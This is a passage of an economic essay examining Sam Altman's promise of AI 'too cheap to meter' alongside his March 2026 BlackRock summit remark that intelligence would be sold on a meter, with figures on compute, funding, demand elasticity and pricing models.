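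Altman also wrote in the essay that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. This is roughly what his rate of price decline implies. A price that falls tenfold each year falls ten-billion-fold in ten years, and there are about eight billion people. If AI that could do one person's thinking cost $1 in 2025, doing everyone's would have cost $8 billion then and would cost 80 cents in 2035. The prediction depends on the rate lasting the whole decade and on AI being able to do a person's thinking.

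### Intelligence at the cost of electricity

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that the next decade would be about "abundant intelligence and abundant energy" (hearing record, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). The following month, he explained how the two were connected in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*.

The main physical costs of an AI model's answer are the chips, the data centres that house them, and the electricity that runs them. Altman supposed that people would build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. The robots would then take over the whole supply chain, from digging and refining minerals to driving trucks and running factories, and would build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Chips and data centres would become cheap for the same reason as the house in his 2021 essay. They would still need electricity, so the cost of intelligence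 should "eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". He also expected energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, which would presumably lower the remaining cost too.

Altman added that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain how he got the figure. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about three thousandths of a cent. A person who asked 100 questions a day would use $1.24 of electricity in a year. A short chat with GPT-4o cost a developer 0.7 cents at the prices VentureBeat listed in July 2024, about 200 times as much as the electricity for an average query. The ratio is rough because the two figures cover different requests at different dates. But it suggests that nearly all the other costs included in the price would have to disappear before an answer cost close to as little as its electricity.

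Even then, each unit would have a price, because each extra answer uses more electricity and raises the company's power bill. The robots would make construction cheaper, but that would lower only the fixed cost. In Strauss's forecast, by contrast, fuel was cheap and plants were expensive, which is why Terzic could argue for a flat charge. If Altman is right, most of the cost of AI would vary with use, so a charge for each answer would match the company's costs better than a flat fee.

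Charging for usage is worthwhile only if the charge is large enough. A meter that costs $2 a month isn't worth using to track $1.24 of electricity a year. Agents use far more electricity. If the average job in the tests by Desai and colleagues used 1,400 times as much electricity as an average query, in proportion to its price, it would use about half a kilowatt-hour, or 5 cents' worth. A firm that ran a million such jobs a year would use about $48,000 worth of electricity, which a seller would want to track. Cheaper electricity would reduce all these sums, but the firm would still cost far more to serve than the person with 100 questions.

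The weakest step in Altman's argument is its reliance on robots, since no robot could run a mine or a chip plant in June 2025. His sentence about them begins with "if", and he gave no date for the convergence beyond "eventually". Near the end of the essay, though, he wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", and said that this sounded no crazier than the present would have sounded in 2020.

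TechRadar quoted that line and set it against a new paper from Apple, *The illusion of thinking*, which reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero once a problem became complex enough. The paper tested the models' abilities, not their cost, and models have improved a great deal since. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid growth, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* and asked whether his timeline was too short. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi mocked Altman's assurance that the 2030s might not be wildly different because people would still love their families and swim in lakes, which people also did in 1000 BCE.

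Altman made a bolder claim on July 22, when he said at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that it looked as if "we're about to deliver on 'intelligence too cheap to meter.'" The wording comes from Lichtenberg (2025), *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*, which Fortune drafted with generative AI and had an editor check. In Lichtenberg's account, Altman based the claim on past price cuts rather than on robots, saying that OpenAI had cut the cost of "each unit of intelligence" more than tenfold in each of the last five years. He also described a programming task that would once have taken an expert days, and that AI had finished in five minutes for "less than a dollar's worth of compute tokens", a price that depends on counting the tokens used.

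### From cheaper models to more capacity

Two months later, Altman wrote about shortage in *Abundant Intelligence*, posted on 23 September 2025 according to the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (*Sam Altman*, 2025). He proposed "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week", but expected it to take years to reach that rate. A gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear reactor, so at that rate the plan would need the equivalent of 52 new reactors a year.

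The essay doesn't use the words "cheap", "price" or "cost". Altman argued for building more compute because ten gigawatts might let AI find a cure for cancer or give every student on earth a personal tutor, and with too little compute, someone would have to choose between them. He also called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", so he evidently expected to sell whatever OpenAI built.

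In a 2026 podcast interview, Altman recalled that early in 2025 OpenAI was afraid its revenue would not keep up with the compute it was buying. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an article by Long Yue (龙玥) on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the company expanded into consumer apps and media partly to have a use for the processors if sales were slow. Altman said this now sounded absurd because revenue had grown so steeply. He added that when OpenAI first approached suppliers about buying on such a scale, almost all of them told the company it was crazy.

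By October, however, Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that it was "brutally difficult" to have enough infrastructure for the demand OpenAI was seeing, and that he now spent most of his time on this. He called the infrastructure spending a "company scale bet" on the timing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was working on the same problem, and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, told Fortune (2025) that he had a "maniacal focus" on making sure there was enough compute in the world.

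Stratechery also asked about Sora, OpenAI's new app for making videos. Altman said people were using it to make funny clips for three friends, and no form of advertising could cover the cost of that. He said that in some cases users would have to pay for what they generated, so five months before the summit he already expected to charge by use for at least one popular product.

Cowen asked Altman that month why the industry didn't just make more of the processors that AI runs on. "Because we need to make more electrons," Altman said, meaning electricity. He expected natural gas to ease the shortage at first, and fusion and solar power to dominate in the long run. The cheap energy he expected therefore depends partly on fusion, which the nuclear industry later said was the source Strauss had meant. Cowen remarked that energy might get a bit more expensive in the short run. That would raise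 the minimum price of AI described in *The Gentle Singularity*.

Cowen also questioned the building programme, suggesting that superintelligence might not need much compute and that a company buying so much of it was betting against progress. Altman agreed that people would learn to make very smart models with much less. But he said that people always want more energy when it is cheaper, and that they would always want more compute too: "I'll take that bet every day." He was more worried that a different kind of computer, perhaps one that works with light, would make the present machines obsolete, and OpenAI would have to buy everything again except the energy supply.

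The journalist John Battelle (2026) made a similar objection in January, in *AI Can’t Cost This Much (Predictions 2026, #8)*. OpenAI had by then committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion with its partners. Battelle predicted that innovation would cut the cost of delivering AI so much in 2026 that OpenAI would never spend the money. He admitted that he was arguing from historical analogy, not figures.

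Altman's reply to Cowen would also answer Battelle, if demand is elastic enough. Suppose engineers cut the compute needed for an answer to a tenth. If people then ask for five times as many answers, OpenAI needs half as much compute as before, and Battelle is right. If they ask for twenty times as many, it needs twice as much. But elastic demand is also a problem for "too cheap to meter", which depends on spare capacity. The more use grows as prices fall, the harder it is to build enough for everyone. Altman discussed the question for software at a town hall with AI builders. He began with what cheaper code would mean for software engineers, according to Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter*.

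Both interviewers also asked who would pay. Stratechery cited an estimate that OpenAI's deals were worth a trillion dollars, and Altman said he expected OpenAI's revenue to cover it, with help on financing until the revenue arrived. Cowen pointed out that the smartest model has a large fixed cost, while a rival with a much simpler one can book a hotel for almost nothing, so commissions on bookings won't pay for research. Altman agreed, and said OpenAI would make its money from scientific discoveries that only the smartest model could make, and that companies like his would earn more at lower margins. If that worked, ordinary users wouldn't have to cover the fixed cost. But he didn't yet know how to do it, and spoke of wanting to "figure out a way". Gazetteer SF's *There’s no free lunch* (2026), a commentary that looked back at a podcast Altman recorded about *The Intelligence Age*, complained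 that AI leaders had forgotten that someone always has to pay, although Altman was discussing that question at length by late 2025.

### Which promise is in which text

| Text | Low price per unit | Enough supply | Wide distribution of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moore's Law for Everything*, March 2021 | For labour and goods, not AI itself | Not discussed | Yes, through taxes and a yearly payment |
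| *The Intelligence Age*, September 2024 | Cheaper compute, as a goal | Needed to avoid scarcity | A warning about a tool for the rich |
| *Three Observations*, February 2025 | Tenfold cheaper each year | Not promised | Through low prices, perhaps with a "compute budget" |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | Near the cost of electricity | In the 2030s | A goal, once AI is safe |
| Washington remarks, July 2025 | "About to deliver" | Not promised | Gains spread as they did with the transistor |
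| *Abundant Intelligence*, September 2025 | Not mentioned | A gigawatt a week | Access to AI may become a human right |

After the summit, OpenAI still used "abundance" to combine several claims. In *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), the word means more capable intelligence for more people at a lower cost. That covers price and access, but people can have access to AI and still lose more from it than they gain.

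Altman's view of distribution changed more than his view of price. In 2021 he wanted a new tax because he thought most people would otherwise lose out, however cheap goods became. By February 2025 he still worried that the balance between capital and labour could "easily get messed up", and thought this might need early intervention. But he also saw many ways in which "relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible" would be enough. In Washington that July he compared AI to the transistor, whose value had spread through the whole economy as higher productivity.

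The comparison is reasonable for people who use AI in their work. It is less reassuring for someone whose employer replaces her $60,000 salary with $600 worth of tokens. She can buy the same tokens, but so can everyone who might have hired her. The payments Altman proposed in 2021 would have given her some income. The "compute budget" he floated in 2025 would give everyone on Earth the use of a lot of AI, but it would require metering each person's use.

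## What Altman said at the BlackRock summit on 11 March 2026

BlackRock manages about $14 trillion for its clients, so the summit brought Altman before people who could help pay for the compute he wanted. The firm held the one-day event in Washington with its subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), which invests in energy, transport, water and digital networks. BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* (2026) put the investment the United States needs at roughly $10 trillion. Witkowski's *CEOs, lawmakers look to tackle infrastructure ‘bottlenecks’* (2026) reports that BlackRock was worried that data centres needed more capital and labour than the country could readily supply, and that the United States could lose its position in AI as a result.

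Attendance was by invitation. Altman was not yet on the speaker list that BlackRock (2025) issued a month before the event, under a dateline with the wrong year. The list included three cabinet secretaries, five senators from both parties, the heads of Chevron, UPS and the power company NextEra, and the presidents of two large union organisations.

Adebayo Ogunlesi, who founded and runs GIP, interviewed Altman. Ogunlesi is also a senior managing director of BlackRock and sits on its board, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Adebayo Ogunlesi*. He joined OpenAI's board in January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). He therefore had duties to both OpenAI, which was raising money, and BlackRock, which invests it. On stage he used "we" for both companies, as in "we're building our own chip" and "we at BlackRock". When OpenAI's funding round closed twenty days later, funds affiliated with BlackRock were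 among the investors. Ogunlesi's questions were friendly, and he never asked how OpenAI could charge by usage for intelligence if it was too cheap to meter.

BlackRock's account dates the summit to 11 March, as does Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026), published that day. Some accounts put the conversation in May. The mistake seems to start with Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* (2026), which called the appearance "recent" and embedded a post on X dated 25 May. Noqta's *Altman Pitches AI as a Metered Utility Like Electricity at BlackRock Summit* (2026) cited Tom's Guide and gave 25 May as the date of the talk.

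Rev's transcript starts partway through an answer. A summary by TeamDay, which wrongly names Fink as the interviewer, fills in some of the gap. Altman had said that the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people) no longer meant much, and had proposed two other thresholds. One was the point at which data centres hold more of the world's cognitive capacity than people do, which he thought might come in late 2028. The other, where the transcript begins, was the point at which chief executives, presidents and Nobel-winning scientists can't do their jobs without relying heavily on AI.

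### What the $110 billion was for

Ogunlesi then turned to OpenAI's latest funding round, which he had asked ChatGPT to compare with money raised on the public markets. He said the round was four times as large as the biggest share offering ever, which raised about $25 billion for the Saudi oil company Aramco, and asked what OpenAI was spending all the money on.

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) had announced the funding round on 27 February. Amazon was to invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank were to invest $30 billion each. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Some of the money would go back to Amazon and Nvidia, because OpenAI had also agreed to use large amounts of computing capacity from both companies.

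Amazon said it would invest $15 billion first, and the other $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). GeekWire found that the filings allowed Amazon to pay the rest earlier and that the definition of the milestone was redacted. By the end of March, more investors had joined and the total was $122 billion.

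Altman answered that infrastructure was one of the hardest parts of the business because OpenAI needed so much of it and had to commit to it so far ahead. He said he had never seen another industry quite like it. If demand kept growing at the present rate, he said, a company had to do "some pretty unusual things". OpenAI, for example, spent heavily on infrastructure "in advance of revenue" and had started to sell advertising, which he said was perhaps "not the most profitable thing we could do".

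When the round closed, OpenAI (2026) reported that it was taking in $2 billion a month. At that rate, $110 billion was about four and a half years of revenue. Its advertising trial was bringing in a little over $100 million a year, less than half a percent of revenue.

Altman attributed this behaviour to a "fundamental belief in abundance of intelligence". He said one of the most important things in the future was to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", which he called an old phrase from the energy industry. He wanted to "flood the world with intelligence", so that people would use it for everything and the next generation wouldn't think about it. He said everybody would have "access to geniuses, as many as they need".

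In context, the phrase explained why OpenAI was building before it had the customers and looking for income other than users' payments. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and about 50 million individual subscribers, so the great majority paid nothing. Advertising fits this approach well because it could cover some of the cost of serving them without charging them by usage.

Altman was also more cautious at the summit than he had been eight months earlier, when he claimed that OpenAI was "about to deliver" on "too cheap to meter". This time he described an aim and gave no date. He added that OpenAI had always been capacity-constrained and he expected it to stay that way unless it changed what it did.

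### Tokens on a meter

Ogunlesi then asked about capacity. He had often heard Altman say that compute was revenue, and asked him to explain. Altman replied that the business of OpenAI and every other company selling AI models would look like "selling tokens". The cost would depend on the model's size and how much reasoning it did. Some customers would run AI in the background all the time, and others would save money by running it only when they needed it. A few would spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, "someday billions", on one valuable problem.

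Altman then said he saw a future in which intelligence was "a utility like electricity or water" and people would "buy it from us on a meter" and use it for whatever they wanted.

Even in this answer, the range of bills is enormous, and no company would sell the largest jobs without metering them. At the $40 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a billion dollars would buy 25 trillion tokens. OpenAI's service for developers was processing about 15 billion tokens a minute in March, so a single billion-dollar problem would use as many tokens as all the service's customers used in about 28 hours.

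Altman used the comparison to utilities to describe how people would buy AI and how widely they would use it. He didn't say that metered tokens would replace subscriptions or the free version of ChatGPT. He also didn't propose that the government regulate OpenAI's prices or require it to serve everyone, as it often does with utilities.

Press accounts often reverse the order of Altman's two remarks. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* quoted the remark about a meter first and wrote that Altman "expanded on this idea" with the line about "too cheap to meter". Tom's Guide used the same order and treated the older phrase as reinforcement. That order makes "too cheap to meter" look like an attempt to soften a sales plan. In the transcript, Altman stated that aim first, in answer to a question about spending, and described the meter later, in answer to a separate question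 about income.

The wording of the two remarks seems reliable, since several outlets quote them in nearly the same form. Rev's transcript has errors elsewhere, such as "impute supply" in the passage that follows, where Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) has "compute supply", which makes sense. Blaze Media was probably working from the recording, since it kept Altman's "you knows", which Rev left out.

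### The argument for flooding the market

Altman went straight on from the meter to what would happen if OpenAI didn't have enough to sell. His argument was roughly this:

1. Demand for AI will keep rising steeply.
2. If there is too little compute to meet it, OpenAI will be unable to sell to everyone, or the price will get "really high" and AI will go to rich people, or society will decide centrally which uses get the compute.
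3. Each of these outcomes is bad.
4. With enough compute, none of them needs to happen.
5. So the best course is to "just flood the market".

The first premise is a forecast, which Altman supported later in the conversation with a story from a recent trip to India. Large companies there had asked him how much capacity they could buy and how long they could reserve it, and said they wouldn't let him leave the room until he agreed. Use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had grown about tenfold there in a few months. This is good evidence that customers were afraid of running short in early 2026. It is weaker evidence of demand in 2030, because people who fear a shortage try to reserve more than they need.

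The second premise is ordinary economics. When demand exceeds supply, either the price rises or somebody has to decide who goes without. Fink made a similar point in July, when he said that demand for compute exceeded supply and that smaller organisations could lose out unless compute became much cheaper (IANS's *AI's biggest challenge is power, says BlackRock CEO* (2026)). But Altman's list leaves out OpenAI's own decisions. If the company can't serve everyone and doesn't raise its prices, it has to ration access, which is also central planning, by a company instead of a government. OpenAI already does some of this through weekly limits on subscribers.

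The third premise is mostly political. Lost sales are bad for OpenAI, but whether it is bad to sell AI to the highest bidder depends on what one thinks is fair. A high price directs scarce compute towards uses that people value highly and encourages others to build more. But what people will pay depends on how rich they are as well as how much they need the compute, so a hedge fund may outbid a school that would do more good with it.

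Altman also said that central decisions of this kind "almost always go badly", but gave no example. His comparison with electricity suggests an exception. When power runs short, grid operators try to keep hospitals supplied and cut off other users first, and few people would prefer an auction. Altman later said that the rules and limits on AI "have to be agreed upon by society" through the democratic process. One can consistently want voters to decide how AI may be used and markets to decide who gets it, but the two questions would be hard to separate in a severe shortage.

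The fourth premise obscures the cost of building. The table again assumes a customer who uses 100 units a month when they are free and 20 fewer for every $0.10 added to the price. It shows the price that would fill a given amount of capacity and the revenue the company would then get from each customer. "Doubled" means customers want twice as many units at every price.

| Capacity per customer | Demand | Price that fills it | Monthly revenue |
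|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | Original | $0.30 | $12 |
| 80 units | Original | $0.10 | $8 |
| 80 units | Doubled | $0.30 | $24 |
| 160 units | Doubled | $0.10 | $16 |

With demand unchanged, doubling the compute cuts revenue by a third. If demand doubles as well, revenue doubles, so "compute is revenue" holds, but the price doesn't change and the company hasn't flooded the market. In the last row it does flood the market, and revenue is a third higher than at the start, from four times as much compute. That is worthwhile only if each unit of compute has become much cheaper.

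A company without rivals would therefore do better to build less, but Altman expected plenty of rivals. He told Ogunlesi that the basic science of AI would become common knowledge and would "fit on a T-shirt", and that perhaps the main difference between competitors would be how much infrastructure they had. If the others are going to add supply anyway, a company that holds back only loses customers. This helps explain why companies keep building, even though it doesn't make the building profitable. Semafor's *BlackRock CEO Fink predicts AI ‘bankruptcies’* (2026) reported that Fink said at the same summit he was sure there would be "one or two bankruptcies" among large AI companies, though he was more worried about losing to China than about overspending.

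### Power, efficiency and a cheaper chip

Ogunlesi next asked about Stargate, the $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI and its partners by 2029. Altman described the first site, in Abilene, Texas, where about 10,000 people had been working. Severe weather had shut it down for a while, and there had been many supply problems. According to Blaze Media, it was the only site operating. OpenAI was using it to train what Altman hoped would be the best model in the world, which did not immediately help customers short of capacity. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had just dropped a planned expansion in Texas because of financing trouble, which does not come up in the transcript.

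Asked whether the country could supply enough power, Altman said he was optimistic "in the long term", and listed gas, solar, fission and fusion. In the meantime he was "hoping for a miracle", meaning a large gain in what models can do per watt, "to give us time" to build. If demand grew as he expected, his plan for abundance would depend on efficiency gains to cover the shortfall in power and computing capacity until the power stations and data centres were ready.

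Altman said that getting the same answer to a hard problem cost about 1,000 times less with GPT-5.4, OpenAI's newest model, than with o1, its first reasoning model. He said o1 had come out 16 months earlier, then added that he might be "a little bit wrong on the timeline" and that it might be a little longer.

The 1,000-fold fall in 16 months that Altman claimed is much steeper than his other figures. It works out to about 180-fold a year, or 100-fold a year if the period was really 18 months. *Three Observations* gave a rate of tenfold a year, which comes to about 22-fold over 16 months. He used the same yearly rate in another interview, quoted by The AI Corner, and said there that prices had fallen a hundredfold in two years. Both rates could be right if hard problems became cheaper much faster than ordinary requests, which is possible because a better model may need far less reasoning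 to reach the same answer. But Altman didn't name the problem, or say whether he meant OpenAI's own cost or the price to a customer.

He concluded from it that the industry was still doing things "in dumb ways" and had a lot left to gain, and that people usually find more ways around a constraint than anyone expects. He gave some of the credit to engineers who had rewritten the low-level programs that run on the chips, and to the designers of data centres and their power systems.

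OpenAI was also designing an inference-only chip with the chipmaker Broadcom. Altman said the company wanted the cheapest and most energy-efficient inference chip, "not necessarily the fastest", because agents would need so much inference and energy was short. He called it a limited chip and an "opinionated bet". He expected the first chips back from the factory within a few months and in use at scale by the end of the year. Of everything he described on stage, the chip bears most directly on "too cheap to meter", because it is meant to lower the marginal cost of an answer. More data centres relieve the shortage of computing power but don't reduce the electricity each answer uses.

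The other shortage was of workers. That morning, OpenAI and North America's Building Trades Unions had announced a partnership to expand apprenticeships (NABTU press release, 2026). NABTU's member unions represent more than three million construction workers. Altman said the bottleneck in building kept moving, from turbines to transformers to memory chips, but when he asked what would speed things up, he was always told more skilled tradespeople.

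Ogunlesi also asked about China. Altman thought the United States was probably ahead overall, with the most capable models. He said China was building infrastructure faster and led in the "cheapest inference usage" for models two generations old.

### Falling GDP and the balance between labour and capital

Near the end, Ogunlesi suggested that AI could make the economy immensely more productive. Altman agreed, but said we would have to change how we measure that. He could imagine a long productivity boom and a very long period of deflation, in which quality of life kept rising while GDP, "in the way we currently measure it", went "down and down". He said he didn't know what it would mean to live in a "forever deflationary world".

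GDP adds up what people pay for what the economy produces, so it can fall when things get cheaper. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 for a piece of advice, and AI then offers equally good advice for $3. If people buy ten times as much of it, they spend $30 instead of $300. They are better off, but GDP in current dollars is $270 lower.

Statisticians also publish "real" GDP, which adjusts for price changes. If they counted the AI's advice as the same service at a hundredth of the price, real GDP would go up. If they treated it as a new product, they could miss most of the gain. Altman's prediction is therefore easiest to defend for GDP in current dollars. Even then, it depends on the lawyer not moving on to other work that pays as much.

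The example also shows how GDP could shrink while OpenAI grows. AI companies gain $30 in new revenue, while total spending on legal advice falls by 90 percent. Deflation would still be a danger to these companies, because a company that borrows to build owes the same number of dollars even if the price of its tokens falls. Altman didn't discuss this, although much of his audience financed assets that take decades to pay off.

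Ogunlesi asked whether people were thinking about these challenges in the right way. Altman said they were starting to, but that if there were an easy answer someone would have acted on it already, and "I don't think anyone knows what to do." He then recalled a remark he had seen online, that societies have spent centuries learning to manage scarcity and must now quickly learn to manage abundance. Half an hour earlier he had described a company that was always short of capacity, so the abundance he meant was still to come.

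Altman went on to say that capitalism has depended on "somewhat of a power balance between labor and capital", and that if in many current jobs it is hard to "outwork a GPU" (the kind of processor that runs AI), "then that changes". *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) made this sound more definite than it was. The headline drops the "if", and the article puts his line about nobody knowing what to do after the remark about labour, although he had said it earlier, about the whole set of problems.

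Still, his worry was real, and he had raised it in 2021, when he proposed a yearly tax on companies and land as an answer. He made no similar proposal at the summit. He said he was not a "long-term jobs doomer" and believed people would find new things to do, but he expected the next few years to be "a painful adjustment". Ogunlesi closed by suggesting that they return in five years to see how things had gone, and Altman agreed.

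## Can intelligence be both metered and too cheap to meter?

Most of the early reactions to the talk were about metering. In March 2026 Gizmodo wrote that Altman's comparison with electricity and water called up the "nightmarish image" of someone who can't pay the intelligence bill. Blaze Media observed that people need those services to live and often see them as human rights. It also highlighted his warning that AI would go to the rich if there wasn't enough of it. Altman had offered that as a reason to build more, but as Blaze Media noted, he seemed to want the new supply to come through OpenAI, which would leave people dependent on the company.

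Gizmodo also took "utility" as a hint that the government would have to subsidise AI. It recalled that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said she expected a federal "backstop" for the company's data-centre financing, and that Altman had called the government "the insurer of last resort". Both later retreated from the suggestion. Altman asked for no public money in the summit transcript, and American power companies get most of their income from customers, so the word "utility" alone is weak evidence that AI would need subsidies. But regulators normally let a utility charge enough to cover its costs and pay its investors a return. That arrangement might appeal to a company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would shift much of the risk of overbuilding to customers.

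Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility* presented metered pricing as a possible answer to OpenAI's losses, which a January report had put at $14 billion for 2026. That seems doubtful, since developers had already been paying by the token for years, and metered pricing reduces losses only if each token sells for more than it costs to produce.

Supporters of metering also had a good case. Tom's Guide pointed out that most people don't generate their own electricity, and that thousands of companies already rent AI in a similar way by sending requests to someone else's model. A small firm with $5 worth of work can buy $5 worth of tokens without owning a processor or signing a yearly contract. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* reported the view that metering could widen access if enough infrastructure is built, though it might also add another charge to household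 bills.

Economists at the Toulouse School of Economics make another case for metering in *How should AI be priced?* They argue that charging every customer the same price per token suits a seller who wants to maximise the total value people get from AI, and that it suggests companies are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. A seller seeking short-term profit would do better with a more elaborate scheme, such as a flat fee that captures most of what the service is worth to each customer, as in Odlyzko's example of Alice and her ten websites.

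### A plain contradiction

Taken literally, Altman's two statements can't both be true. Both were about the future of the same product. He also said that the business of OpenAI and "every other model provider" would look like selling tokens, which leaves little room for unmetered use.

But the statements contradict each other only if they apply to the same customers at the same time, and Altman didn't say they did. He also introduced "too cheap to meter" as a borrowed phrase that "didn't quite work" for energy, so he probably didn't mean it as a literal promise.

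### Very cheap, with a large bill

Perhaps "too cheap to meter" just means very cheap. Much of the talk fits this reading. Altman worried about high prices, wanted a cheap inference chip, and was proud of how far the cost of solving a hard problem had fallen. He was also talking about cost per unit when he used the phrase at the Federal Reserve in July 2025, as Lichtenberg reported.

His hope that intelligence will be something "the future generation doesn't think about" is harder to reconcile with metering. Many of the Bell System's flat-rate customers wanted to avoid thinking about each call. A low price per call doesn't entirely remove that worry, but it can come close. Most American cities meter tap water, and hardly anyone thinks about the cost of a glass.

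People do think about the cost of filling a swimming pool. A low unit price can go with a large bill, and how large depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, use is proportional to price^(−e). Spending is price times use, so it is proportional to

price × price^(−e) = price^(1 − e).

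The table shows what happens when the price falls tenfold.

| Elasticity (e) | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | About a third as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 10 times as much |

At an elasticity of 1.5, a tenfold price cut leads someone who spent $20 a month on AI to spend $63. She is better off, because she gets 32 times as much use and could have kept her old usage for $2. But if her employer or her children's school comes to expect the heavier use, the extra $43 may no longer feel optional to her. Gizmodo's worry about the bill and Altman's promise of a low price could both turn out to be justified.

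The seller's revenue more than triples, but its profit depends on costs. Suppose a company sells 100 units at $10 each and each costs $5 to supply, for a profit of $500. If the price falls to $1 and the cost to 50 cents, it sells about 3,160 units and its profit rises to about $1,580. If the cost falls only to $1, it sells the same number of units but makes no profit.

Investors in data centres care about how much capacity the extra use requires. If the price falls because chips and buildings have become cheaper, 32 times as much use needs 32 times as much computing power. If it falls because models need only a tenth as much computing per token, that use needs only 3.2 times as much, which still benefits data centre owners. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same improvement would leave about two thirds of existing capacity idle. So Altman's message to BlackRock's clients, that AI would become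 extremely cheap and that they should pay for much more capacity, makes most sense if demand is elastic.

The best measurement so far doesn't show that the price elasticity of demand is above 1. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same downloadable model at different prices, so the researchers held quality constant by comparing those companies' sales of one model on one day. They found an elasticity of 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 1.5.

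Even 1.11 is probably too high for the market as a whole. When one seller cuts its price, it takes customers from others offering the same model, and those customers add nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers. Demirer and colleagues therefore concluded that price cuts were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which also used OpenRouter's records, found demand fairly insensitive to price overall, with some sign that very cheap models increase total use.

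Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the long run may be different, because firms take time to decide what to use AI for. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that when tokens get cheaper, firms do more of what they were already doing and also switch to more complicated agents, which use more tokens for each job. The switch to agents raises demand at every price, and an experiment that compares prices on a single day can't detect it. The argument is theoretical but plausible, since agents use many more tokens than chats.

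The distinction between the short and the long run also matters for Altman's warning about prices. If supply falls 10 percent short of demand at the current price, the price must rise by about 7 percent to close the gap when the elasticity is 1.5, and by about 23 percent when it is 0.5. A shortage therefore restricts AI to the rich most quickly when demand is inelastic, but flooding the market is most profitable when demand is elastic. Both conditions can hold if customers respond slowly, putting up with high prices this year but finding many new uses for cheap tokens over five years.

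*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) suggests that a given shortage could cause larger price swings as AI spreads to uses that can't wait for prices to fall, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The same happens in electricity markets. The paper treats demand from these uses as the least sensitive to price. It treats demand from business software as somewhat more sensitive, from consumer chatbots as moderately sensitive, and from small developers as very sensitive. The paper assigns these sensitivities by judgement, though the order seems sensible.

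### Free chats and metered agents

A third possibility is that ordinary use becomes free or flat-rate while heavy use remains metered. This best fits the earlier test for a meter, under which extra agent jobs should be metered but a subscriber's extra chats should not.

Suppose a company has 100 customers, of whom 95 each send 300 short chats a month and five each run 100 agent jobs of average size. At the November list prices for the most capable models, the 95 chat users account for about $510 of use and the five agent users for about $12,000. If the chats run on OpenAI's cheapest model instead, they account for about $6. A company that metered only the five agent users would still be charging by use for nearly all of its costs.

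Altman's remarks partly support this reading. He mentioned advertising, which can pay for light users, shortly before "too cheap to meter", and he brought up metering while describing customers who keep AI running in the background or spend millions on one problem. But he never distinguished between ordinary and heavy use. He also said that "people" would buy intelligence on a meter, which is an odd way to describe large companies.

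A bigger difficulty is that free use limited to short chats would leave out most of what Altman promised. He said everyone should have access to "geniuses, as many as they need" in any field. A genius who works on a problem for a week is an agent, which uses many more tokens than a short chat and so costs more to run. The companies would have to keep expanding free use as agents got cheaper.

### A distant aim and a business plan

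Finally, "too cheap to meter" could be Altman's long-term goal, and metered sales could be how OpenAI funds itself until then. Fortune (2026) reported the talk this way, describing "too cheap to meter" as OpenAI's "ultimate goal" and the utility comparison as an account of how the company would sell AI. Altman spoke about abundance in general terms, as something for a future generation, and was much more concrete about selling tokens.

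But Altman introduced the meter with "we see a future" too. He didn't say it would be temporary, or what would make OpenAI give it up. *When Intelligence Becomes a Commodity* argues that the first AI companies are unlikely to settle voluntarily for a utility's modest returns while they can still hope for a technology platform's profits. A company that earns its income by the token would need outside pressure, probably from competitors, to stop charging that way.

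Some reasons for charging by the job would also remain if tokens became very cheap. *The Headless Firm* (2026) addresses "too cheap to meter" and argues that tasks would still have a marginal cost, because people ask for more reasoning per task when tokens are cheaper, and because somebody has to pay for the mistakes of an agent that acts by itself. It defines this cost as the cost of computing plus the expected cost of an error, which is roughly the chance of an error times the amount at stake.

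Suppose an agent makes a $50,000 payment, the computing costs one cent, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent sends the money to the wrong account and loses it. The expected loss is $5, or 500 times the computing cost. If the seller accepts responsibility for mistakes, it has to charge for each payment even if tokens are free. If the customer keeps the risk, as buyers of plain tokens usually do, the seller has no such cost to recover.

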